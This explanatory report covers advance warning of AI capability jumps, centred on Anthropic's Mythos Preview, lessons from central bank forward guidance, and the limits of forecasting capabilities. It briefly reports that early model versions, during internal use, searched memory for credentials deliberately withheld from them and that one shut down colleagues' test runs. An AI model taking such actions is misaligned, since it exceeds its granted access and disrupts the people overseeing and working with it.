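# Advance notice of AI capability jumps: can early warning help society prepare?

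## What is advance notice of a capability jump?

In AI policy, advance notice means telling others about a capability jump before the model behind it is generally available. A capability jump occurs when a new model can do something consequential that earlier models could not do, or could not do reliably or cheaply. Developers usually know of a jump first, because they test and use a model for weeks before they sell it. Software makers, hospitals, schools and governments find out later, and then need months to make some of the necessary changes.

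In the best-known case, the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than nearly all human experts at finding vulnerabilities (security flaws in software) and building exploits (working methods of abusing those flaws). Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

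### From training plan to imitation

Advance notice is possible because a capability exists for some time before the public can use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it reaches widely used products and when broader social change begins. What a developer could tell others depends on which of these stages the model has reached.

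Before a large training run begins, the developer knows the planned start and end dates, the amount of computation, the kind of data, where the computers are and who will test the result. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies share all of this, together with the capability level they expect. They already have the information, so writing it down would cost little compared with the run itself. However, they can't reliably list the skills the model will have. *Declare and Justify* (2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that until the company trains a model, predicting its capabilities is "like a fun guessing game". Notice at this stage can therefore include a date and a rough level of ability, but seldom anything more specific.

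During training, the developer saves and tests intermediate versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, mentions early signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities. These worried the company enough that it kept the model out of its staff's coding tools during a 24-hour safety review, the first time it had done this with any model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants developers to share such signs as soon as they find them.

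Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. This internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model it has not released, overlapped with further training and testing. By March the company had evidence from use as well as forecasts, because its researchers were using the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Daily use also revealed problems that the 24-hour review had missed. Early versions searched computer memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them, and one shut down other employees' test runs. Some staff claimed at first that the model had made major research contributions on its own, but colleagues who checked these claims found smaller contributions. A warning sent in the first week of internal use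 could therefore have understated some dangers and overstated some abilities.

Anthropic then gave a limited group access to the model. Outside evaluators and government bodies tested it, and by 7 April some partner companies had been using it for several weeks. The public first learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. The company then confirmed that the model existed and that early customers were trying it.

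Anthropic then released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The product, Fable 5, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Its safeguards pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Release is therefore not always a single event, because the public can receive a model without receiving all of its capabilities.

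The last stage is imitation, when other companies release models with similar abilities. Anthropic expected them to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the announcement, on 23 April (SoftwareReviews, *GPT-5.5-Cyber*). In a British government test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

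Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. GPT-5.5 scored close to an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which some testers had used for their comparisons, but well below the version that partners received in April. Anthropic's estimate of how long other developers would need was too long for a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, but may have been reasonable for one equally capable.

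### Who tells whom what, and when

Notices differ in who gives them, who receives them, what they contain and how long before release they come. Developers usually give them, but a government institute can publish a trend and a journalist can publish a leak. They may go to the public, a government or a few trusted companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would take in reports from developers and pass them to US agencies and private firms. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) would give that job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce.

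Advance notice can contain a forecast, a test result, a date or a conditional promise. In 2025, Google forecast that its Gemini models could reach a critical level for cybersecurity within the "next few months", according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. A conditional promise commits the speaker to an action if something happens. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a developer promising that, if its model can effectively help with weapons of mass destruction, it will deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting that help. If it could not do this, it would neither deploy nor store the model.

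| Notice | Giver | Receiver | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini statement, 2025 | Google | Public | Forecast | "Next few months", no named release |
| Training schedule, as Belfield proposes | Developer | Public or home government | Dates, expected capability level | Before training |
| If-then commitment | Developer | Public | Conditional promise | Open |
| Clearinghouse report, as O’Brien and colleagues propose | Developer | US agencies, then private firms | Observed capability | Early, ideally before any public disclosure |
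| Leaked draft, 26 March 2026 | Anthropic, by accident | Public | Test results and release plan | 75 days before Fable 5 |
| Mythos Preview announcement, 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Public | Test results | 63 days before Fable 5 |

An honest forecast can still be wrong about the world, while a promise depends on what the speaker later chooses to do. Central banks' guidance on interest rates involves the same distinction. In a May 2026 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic made both a forecast and a promise. It predicted that models with similar hacking skills would soon be more widely available, and it promised a general release of its own once it had much stronger safeguards, "in the near future". It gave no date, and Fable 5 appeared 18 days later. A hospital's IT department could have learned from the update that it should hurry, but not how much time it had.

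### Notice, early access and delay

When Mythos Preview was announced, its developer warned everyone, gave some organisations a tool, and withheld that tool from everybody else. A developer could do these three things separately.

A warning alone is enough when the response does not require the model. A company can install updates faster, require a second proof of identity at login or rehearse its recovery from an attack without using Mythos Preview. Early access also lets organisations use the model to find their own security flaws before an attacker does, but only if the developer picks them.

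Delaying or blocking a release changes who has a capability, whether or not anyone has heard of it. In the spring of 2026, the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, weeks after the warning about it had gone out. Companies also sometimes release a capability without advance notice, announcing it on the day they start to sell it.

The distinction matters for judging the evidence. If the 50 organisations are safer today, the reason may be the model they used, the weeks when others didn't have it, or the alarm the announcement raised. Only the alarm is an effect of the notice itself.

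### Avoid, defend, remedy

Warning is useful only if people can do something with the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what they could do, based on five steps that lead from a capability to harm. Someone develops the capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm causes further damage. Most AI safety policy targets the first two steps, by making models refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who can use them. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and targets the last three. The paper compares this division to climate policy, where cutting emissions is one task and building for a warmer climate is another.

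Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people. In the example, a criminal uses a language model to write such messages to staff at an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's files and sells them to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon.

- The company can help to *avoid* the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. Governments can help by making punishment likely.
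- It can *defend* against messages that arrive anyway. Staff training and warning software lower the chance that a message works, and rules that let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval, limit what the criminal can reach.
- It can *remedy* a theft that has already succeeded. False documents on the servers make the stolen set less useful, and a government can reduce the incentives for engineers with unwritten know-how to work for the buyer.

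None of these measures changes the AI model, and several do not involve AI at all. A company can book a training course within weeks, but reorganising who may open which file can take far longer. With early information, people have a more accurate picture of the threat and more time to choose and carry out a response. Bernardi and colleagues cite a precedent in which two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding vulnerabilities to spread.

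In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first model with a capability and the capability's wide availability an "adaptation buffer". This gap closes because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread somewhat. They can also lengthen it through advance notice, by forecasting the capability sooner so that preparation starts earlier.

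How well a society is prepared may affect whether a release is acceptable. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, the same capability can fall above or below the risk threshold depending on how well the society can absorb the harm.

Knowledge does not always lead to action, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Toner doubts that the buffer would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

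### When notice can help

Notice therefore has to be accurate, reach someone able to act, come early enough, and help defenders more than it helps attackers or rival developers.

Even specialists have struggled to give accurate warnings. In November 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI describes its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction, but a network operator who needed a planning figure had little better to use. Warnings can also overstate a jump. Anthropic announced a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found strong evidence for the leap in exploitation, but the surge in discoveries could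 partly reflect a sudden rise in company spending on the search. This matters because better exploitation mainly calls for faster repair of known flaws.

A correct warning may still go to people who cannot use it. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of flaws because they had no time to fix them. For biological risks from AI, government and industry have no established arrangements for sharing information, according to the security policy publication War on the Rocks, whereas those in cybersecurity are comparatively developed. Belfield lists schools, job centres and retraining providers among those who could prepare, but in practice they would depend on a public notice.

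If attackers gain a capability *N* days after the notice and defenders need *R* days to put protection in place, the protection is ready in time only when *N* is at least *R*. Serious flaws found with Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, by Anthropic's count in May. That average probably leaves out slow cases, because maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and users must still install each patch. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the April announcement. Had OpenAI released it without restrictions on hacking, defenders would have had about two days to spare at best. As AI research speeds up, *N* can shrink while *R* stays the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that faster technical progress does not speed up human deliberation or the calendars of institutions.

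The balance between defenders and everyone else is the least settled of the four. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model of a developer, a defender and an attacker, in which the defender's safety depends on the gap between its AI capabilities and the attacker's, not on their absolute level. Giving both the same AI model at the same time favours the attacker, because the defender has to build and test a patch for a flaw, while the attacker only has to find a way to exploit it. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the parameter sets tried. The inputs came from a structured elicitation with language models, so the direction of this result is more reliable than the percentages.

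The model concerns access, and a warning without access has a less certain effect. Attackers can read the warning and learn what is now feasible. Competitors can read it too, and Belfield concedes that they might move their own releases forward. Both problems are reasons to limit who is told, but the warning also has to reach everyone who must act on it. Anthropic found a partial way around this for individual flaws. It published a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to release the details once a fix was in place. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the company already had the information.

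## What can be learned from central banks?

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about the likely future path of its interest rate. New Zealand, Norway and Sweden began using it in the 1990s, and by the late 2010s nearly all major central banks did, as Caballero and Simsek note in *Forward Guidance and Financial Conditions* (2026). Economists therefore have about three decades of evidence on what happens when a powerful institution talks about the future, while AI developers have nothing comparable.

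### How a statement changes rates today

A central bank directly controls only a very short-term interest rate, usually for overnight loans, but households and firms mostly borrow for years. Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023) explains that short-term and long-term rates are linked because an investor can either lend for two years or lend for one year and then lend again. The two-year rate therefore stays close to the average of today's one-year rate and the one-year rate that people expect next year.

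A central bank can affect borrowing today by announcing what it expects rates to be later, but the effect depends on how far people believe the announcement. Suppose the one-year rate is 4% and everyone expects it to stay there, so a two-year loan costs about 4% a year. The central bank now announces that it expects the rate to be 2% next year. If lenders believe this, the two-year rate falls at once to about 3%. A firm that borrows $1 million for two years saves about $10,000 a year, and may build a warehouse it would otherwise have postponed, although the central bank hasn't yet changed anything. If lenders think the cut is only 50% likely, they expect a rate of 3% next year on average, and the two-year rate falls only to about 3.5%.

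The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) tried this in August 2003. Its main rate was already down to 1%, but markets expected increases, which pushed up the cost of longer loans. The Fed added a sentence to its statement saying that low rates could continue "for a considerable period". Its chair, Alan Greenspan, assured a sceptical colleague that the phrase was very flexible, but the next day the *Wall Street Journal* called it a "surprise commitment" in a headline. The Fed raised rates ten months later.

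### Forecasts and promises

Greenspan and the newspaper had read the same sentence in two ways. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) named both. *Delphic* guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of what the central bank will probably do. *Odyssean* guidance is a promise by the central bank. It is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

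It can be hard to tell whether a central bank is making a forecast or a promise. In January 2012 the Fed said it expected exceptionally low interest rates until "late 2014". This could have been a forecast that the economy would stay weak, or a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. A firm might invest less if it heard a forecast and more if it heard a promise.

Campbell and colleagues found signs that professional forecasters had long treated Fed statements as Delphic. Between 1994 and 2007, when a statement surprised markets into expecting higher interest rates, forecasters lowered their predictions for unemployment and raised those for inflation. Higher rates should do the opposite, so the forecasters seem to have concluded that the Fed knew something good about the economy. Similarly, Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview was evidence of what the model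 could do.

### Why promises are useful but hard to keep

The main case for promising applies when a central bank has cut its rate to zero and can't easily go lower. It can still promise to keep the rate at zero for longer than it normally would, even after the economy has recovered. People then expect cheap credit and somewhat higher inflation later, so they borrow and spend more now. *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Eggertsson and Woodford, 2003) found that the right kind of credible commitment could largely offset the damage from the zero limit. In the paper's model, even unconventional asset purchases have no effect if people expect the bank to ignore its past promises when it sets policy.

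But the bank has a reason to break its promise. Suppose it promises in year one to keep rates at zero through year three. People spend more and the economy recovers. By year three inflation is rising, and the promise has already had its effect. Keeping it now would only bring higher inflation, so the bank would prefer to raise rates. If people foresee this in year one, they won't believe the promise and it will have no effect. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, and Campbell and colleagues trace it to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A central bank has only its reputation to hold it to its plan.

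An AI developer would face a similar temptation. Suppose it announces a model and promises not to release it for 60 days, and defenders plan their repairs around that date. On day 30, a rival releases a similar model. The developer now loses customers by waiting, and the delay protects defenders less because attackers can use the rival's model. Defenders who expected the developer to release early in this situation would not have counted on the full 60 days.

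One remedy is to state the exceptions in advance. In 2011 Charles Evans, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, proposed that the Fed keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The inflation condition would have let the Fed drop the promise when keeping it would do the most harm. The Fed adopted a similar rule in December 2012, with thresholds of 6.5% for unemployment and 2.5% for expected inflation.

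### How much guidance has achieved

In *Forward Guidance and Expectation Formation*, Sutherland (2022) identified 238 changes in guidance in the policy statements of eight central banks from 1990 to 2021. Sutherland scored each change as pointing towards higher or lower interest rates, then compared the scores with 48,911 revisions that professional forecasters made to their rate forecasts. The comparison controlled for actual rate changes, asset purchases and each forecaster's changing view of inflation and growth.

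On average, forecasters moved their one-year-ahead forecasts by 0.05 percentage points in the intended direction. This is small, because central banks often change rates by 0.25 points at a time and a change in guidance can imply several such changes. Forecasters had probably anticipated some of the guidance, since the effect was almost twice as large when the guidance was a clear surprise. The effect also shrank over time, from about 0.11 points in 1990–98 to 0.03 in 2013–21, partly because short-term rates near zero had little room to fall.

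The theoretical argument that explicit promises make guidance more effective is much stronger than the evidence. In the data up to 2019, a promise added about 0.15 points to the effect of a change in guidance. When Sutherland included 2020 and 2021, the extra effect fell to 0.03 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Only four of the eight banks had ever made such a promise, three of them during the pandemic, when much else was changing.

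Even accurate guidance can have drawbacks. In Caballero and Simsek's mathematical model, traders who know the central bank's plans face less uncertainty, so they are more willing to trade against random swings in prices, which helps to stabilise the economy. But prices also react immediately to news about later policy, and this reaction may be wrong for the current economy. In May 2013, for example, the Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, said the Fed might soon slow its bond purchases if the labour market kept improving. Mortgage rates rose straight away, although the Fed was still buying as many bonds as before and the recovery that would have justified tighter credit had not yet happened. In September the Fed left its purchases unchanged.

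Caballero and Simsek conclude that central banks should say more when markets are noisier and policy is harder to predict, but should not always disclose everything they know. They base this on theory and past episodes rather than a new measurement, but the drawback of disclosure they identify could also apply to warnings about AI. If a developer announces that its next model will do the work of junior accountants, students may abandon accounting courses long before employers need fewer accountants.

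### Australia's promise that wasn't one

The Reserve Bank of Australia has published a detailed review of the guidance it gave during the pandemic. The wording of that guidance became more specific as the months passed.

| Date | What the RBA told the public | Its interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2020 | No increase until inflation is on course to stay at 2–3% | Cut to 0.25% |
| 3 November 2020 | No increase expected "for at least three years" | Cut to 0.10% |
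| 2 February 2021 | Conditions for an increase not expected "until 2024 at the earliest" | 0.10% |
| 2 November 2021 | No increase before 2024 is still possible, but so is an earlier one | 0.10% |
| 3 May 2022 | Further increases will be needed | Raised to 0.35% |

At first the policy worked. On the day of the March 2020 announcement, the interest rate on three-year government bonds fell by 0.24 percentage points to 0.34%. The RBA can't say how much of this was due to guidance, because it announced cheap loans to banks and a target for the three-year bond rate at the same time. Fixed-rate mortgages became unusually cheap and at their peak made up nearly 45% of new housing loans.

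Inflation then rose much sooner than the RBA had forecast, and the bank raised its rate about 20 months before 2024 began. Its statements had always included economic conditions, but the public remembered the date and mistook a Delphic forecast for an Odyssean commitment. Many people believed the RBA had broken a promise, and its reputation suffered considerably.

The RBA considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but feared this would "muddy" its message of support. It never publicly explained what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. The bond target also made it harder to drop the date, because doing so would have undermined the target.

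The guidance may also have affected the RBA's own judgement. A separate independent review, quoted in InvestorDaily's *Certain choices and judgements made RBA more likely to misjudge inflation*, suggested that the bank may have been less open to raising its inflation forecasts because it might then have had to change its guidance. Critics made a similar complaint about the Fed, which had promised to give long notice before slowing its bond purchases and to finish slowing them before raising rates. A developer that has publicly said a dangerous capability is two years away would likewise have a reason to explain away early test results that suggest otherwise.

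### Can public information crowd out private judgement?

A public forecast can also lead people to rely less on their own information. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, considered people who want to judge the economy correctly but also want to act as others do. Each person has some private information, and everyone hears the same public announcement. Because everyone hears it, the announcement is a better guide than private information to what others will do, so even perfectly rational people give it more weight than its accuracy alone would justify.

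In the model, *y* is the public signal and *x* is a person's private one. Their precisions are α and β, where a higher precision means less random error. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other. Each person's best action is

(α*y* + (1 − *r*)β*x*) / (α + (1 − *r*)β).

If the two signals are equally precise and *r* is 0.75, people give the public signal a weight of 80%, although 50% would give the best estimate of the economy. This matters because private errors tend to cancel out across many people, as Woodford explains, whereas an error in the announcement pushes everyone in the same direction. If α/β is less than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), a slightly more precise announcement makes the overall outcome worse, because people rely on it more while it is still imprecise.

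The main reply came from Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. He pointed out that the expression on the right is never greater than one-eighth, so extra precision can do harm only if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as a single person's private information. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private person or firm.

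In their reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this but pointed out that an announcement has to meet a higher standard to be better than silence. Its precision must be at least 2*r* − 1 times that of private information, which means half as precise when *r* is 0.75 and nearly as precise when *r* is close to 1. They also warned that a central bank looks to markets for information about the economy, and the more it shapes what markets believe, the more that information just reflects its own opinion. James and Lawler (2007) went further and found that disclosure is always undesirable in a version of the model where the central bank can also act directly on what it knows.

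Whether the objection applies to AI depends on the subject of the announcement. A developer that has tested its model knows much more about the model's hacking skills than a hospital does, so Svensson's reply holds for announcements about those skills. But the hospital knows more about its own computers and how long they take to repair, and an accounting firm knows more about which tasks it could safely hand over to AI. A confident public forecast about jobs could therefore be much less accurate than what employers already know, and employers might follow it anyway because they expect their competitors to. Morris and Shin make a similar distinction for central banks, which know their own intentions well but may be no better than others at judging what shares are worth.

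### Current thinking on guidance

Since the inflation of 2021 and 2022, many central banks have moved away from explicit promises about future interest rates. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, has more than halved the length of the statement it issues after each meeting, and chose not to contribute a rate forecast of his own.

Adrian (2026) argues in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, that central banks should seldom commit to a path for interest rates, and that any commitment should have an escape clause. But they should explain their *reaction function*, meaning how their decisions will respond to events. The public needs to know which data matter and what the bank would do about them, not just that the bank will look at the data. For example, an energy shock and a surge in spending can both raise inflation but may call for different responses.

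Adrian recommends using a small number of scenarios. A bank might describe its main forecast, a case where inflation stays high and a case where demand collapses, and say how it would act in each. If one of the less likely cases happens, the public can see the change in policy as part of the plan. Too many scenarios would confuse people, and even with a few, some may mistake a scenario for a commitment.

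### Where the comparison with AI fails

A central bank can promise an interest rate because it sets that rate. An AI developer chooses the data and computing power for a model, but learns what the model can do partly by testing it. Before training, it can therefore only make Delphic statements, or forecasts, about specific abilities. It can make Odyssean promises about things it controls, such as the release date, the safeguards and who gets early access. This difference between central banks and developers is one of degree, since the RBA fully controlled its rate but still misjudged when it would raise it, because it could not foresee inflation.

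A bigger difference is that only the RBA sets Australia's official interest rate, while no single developer decides when attackers will gain a capability. Even if a developer keeps its promise to wait, defenders' plans will fail if a rival releases an equally capable model first. An institute that tests models from several developers can better forecast when a capability will become widely available, but it can't promise a date either.

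Unlike central banks, developers also profit from their announcements, since a claim that a model is dangerously capable can attract customers and investors. People who hear a developer's warning therefore have a reason to suspect advertising that forecasters largely lacked when they read good news into a Fed statement. This makes outside test results more important for AI than for monetary policy.

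Warnings about AI also differ from central bank guidance because attackers can use them. A trader who profits from a central bank's guidance usually helps the bank, since the trade moves long-term rates in the direction the bank wants. But an attacker who acts on a warning about AI defeats its purpose. A developer may therefore not be able to tell everyone the same thing at the same time, as a central bank can.

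Finally, financial markets respond much faster than most organisations that must prepare for AI. Australian bond rates fell on the day of the RBA's announcement because traders only had to revise their expectations, whereas a network operator who believes a warning must still install patches. Evidence that guidance changes expectations is therefore only weak evidence that advance notice would lead organisations to protect themselves in time.

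### What survives

The distinction between forecasts and promises applies almost unchanged to AI developers. A developer that gives an expected release date should say whether it is a forecast or a commitment not to release earlier. The Australian case suggests that many people will still remember only the date.

Adrian's advice on reaction functions is also useful, and may suit AI better than a promised date. A developer could say which test results would make it delay a release, and how it would change its plans if a rival released a similar model first. Planning for a rival's release would partly address the problem of having many developers. The developer would also have named in advance the cases in which it would stop waiting, which would reduce the time-inconsistency problem and give defenders more reason to believe its promise, although the promise would be weaker.

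Those scenarios should include faster-than-expected progress, the case that the RBA left out and that matters most to defenders.

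## Can developers foresee what a new model will do?

A developer can only warn about a capability it foresees. It can forecast quite precisely how well a new model will predict text, and fairly well how the model will score on existing tests. It has a much harder time forecasting what people will manage to do with the model, which is what a hospital or a software company needs to know.

### Predicting the loss

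A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, its loss is about 1.39. At one in three, the loss is about 1.10. Some developers report *perplexity* instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or 4 and 3 in these two cases.

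A *scaling law* relates the loss to the resources that go into training. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *C* is the amount of computation and *E* is the loss that would remain however long training went on, because text is never fully predictable. *A* and α are constants. The developer trains several small models, estimates the constants from them, and works out the loss of a large model before paying for it. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the loss above *E*.

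*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described how closely scaling curves had fitted the data over several orders of magnitude, provided that developers increased model size, data and computation together. This predictability made investing in large models less risky.

However, the formula does not predict when the loss will fall. The loss also depends on budgets and on improvements in method, and outsiders know little about either. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about a seventh of the later annual drop.

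OpenAI may have been less surprised. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the default hypothesis. If it is right, people inside the company could have seen the jump coming.

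### Why test scores can jump

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while a single ability changes abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Their best-known example is three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

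Some of this abruptness comes from how tests are scored. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, for example, has 32 steps. Suppose for simplicity that all are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed on average | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

A tester who counts only complete attacks will record almost no successes until the model is about 90% reliable at each step, and then a sharp rise. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts correspond to a rate of about 95% per step, and Mythos Preview's three to about 96%. The sharp rise is partly an artefact of scoring, but real harm can arrive just as suddenly, because an attacker who completes only nine of 32 steps may have nothing to sell.

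### Predicting test scores

Since 2022, researchers have become better at forecasting scores on particular tests. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used a set of open models, predicting how many problems the model trained with the most computation would solve from the results of the others. The forecasts were useful when they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. When they relied only on smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. Few organizations other than frontier developers can afford a trial run at a hundredth of a frontier model's full size.

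One formula doesn't suit every test, because as models grow, scores on some tasks rise steadily while others level off or fall. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network that learns from the training histories of open models. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. That is accurate enough for most planning, but the method covers only abilities that already have a test.

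Later training adds more uncertainty. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. Models trained with similar amounts of computation can therefore differ widely. To account for this, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates roughly the best score anyone is likely to get from a given amount of computation, instead of the typical score. Defenders need the higher figure because they have to prepare for the most capable model an attacker might use.

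### What current trends predict

People who don't know a developer's plans can still forecast a new model's abilities by extending the trend across public models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares them with skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

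If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is 27 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. The table compares METR's current estimate of *d* with a somewhat slower five months and with the seven months that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33 hours | 86 hours | 270 hours |
| 5 months | 31 hours | 62 hours | 140 hours |
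| 7 months | 30 hours | 49 hours | 89 hours |

The choice hardly changes the forecast for next month, but it changes the forecast for a year ahead from a model that can do about two weeks of a person's work to one that can do almost seven.

The starting point is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. Human times are uncertain because timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the measure, used measured times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest.

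The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the research group Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and at that rate the top score would have reached 169 in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about four months ahead of the trend.

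An error of four months is modest, but the trend line only goes back two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have fallen further behind each month.

One measure can also show a break when others don't. OpenAI's loss changed sharply, but two broad capability indices, including Epoch's, show no corresponding break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's staff suggest models differ in how well they use a long answer to work something out, which the loss does not capture. This is still a hypothesis. For now, a fall in the loss is a reason to test a model sooner, but it does not measure how much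 more the model can do.

### From test scores to real work

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* acknowledges that the recent acceleration may therefore be weaker on other tasks. METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

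In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, although two of the six lead Epoch's index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting an index score into a time horizon adds error, and the companies' figures may depend on which tasks their staff choose to give to AI. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a thirtyfold gap.

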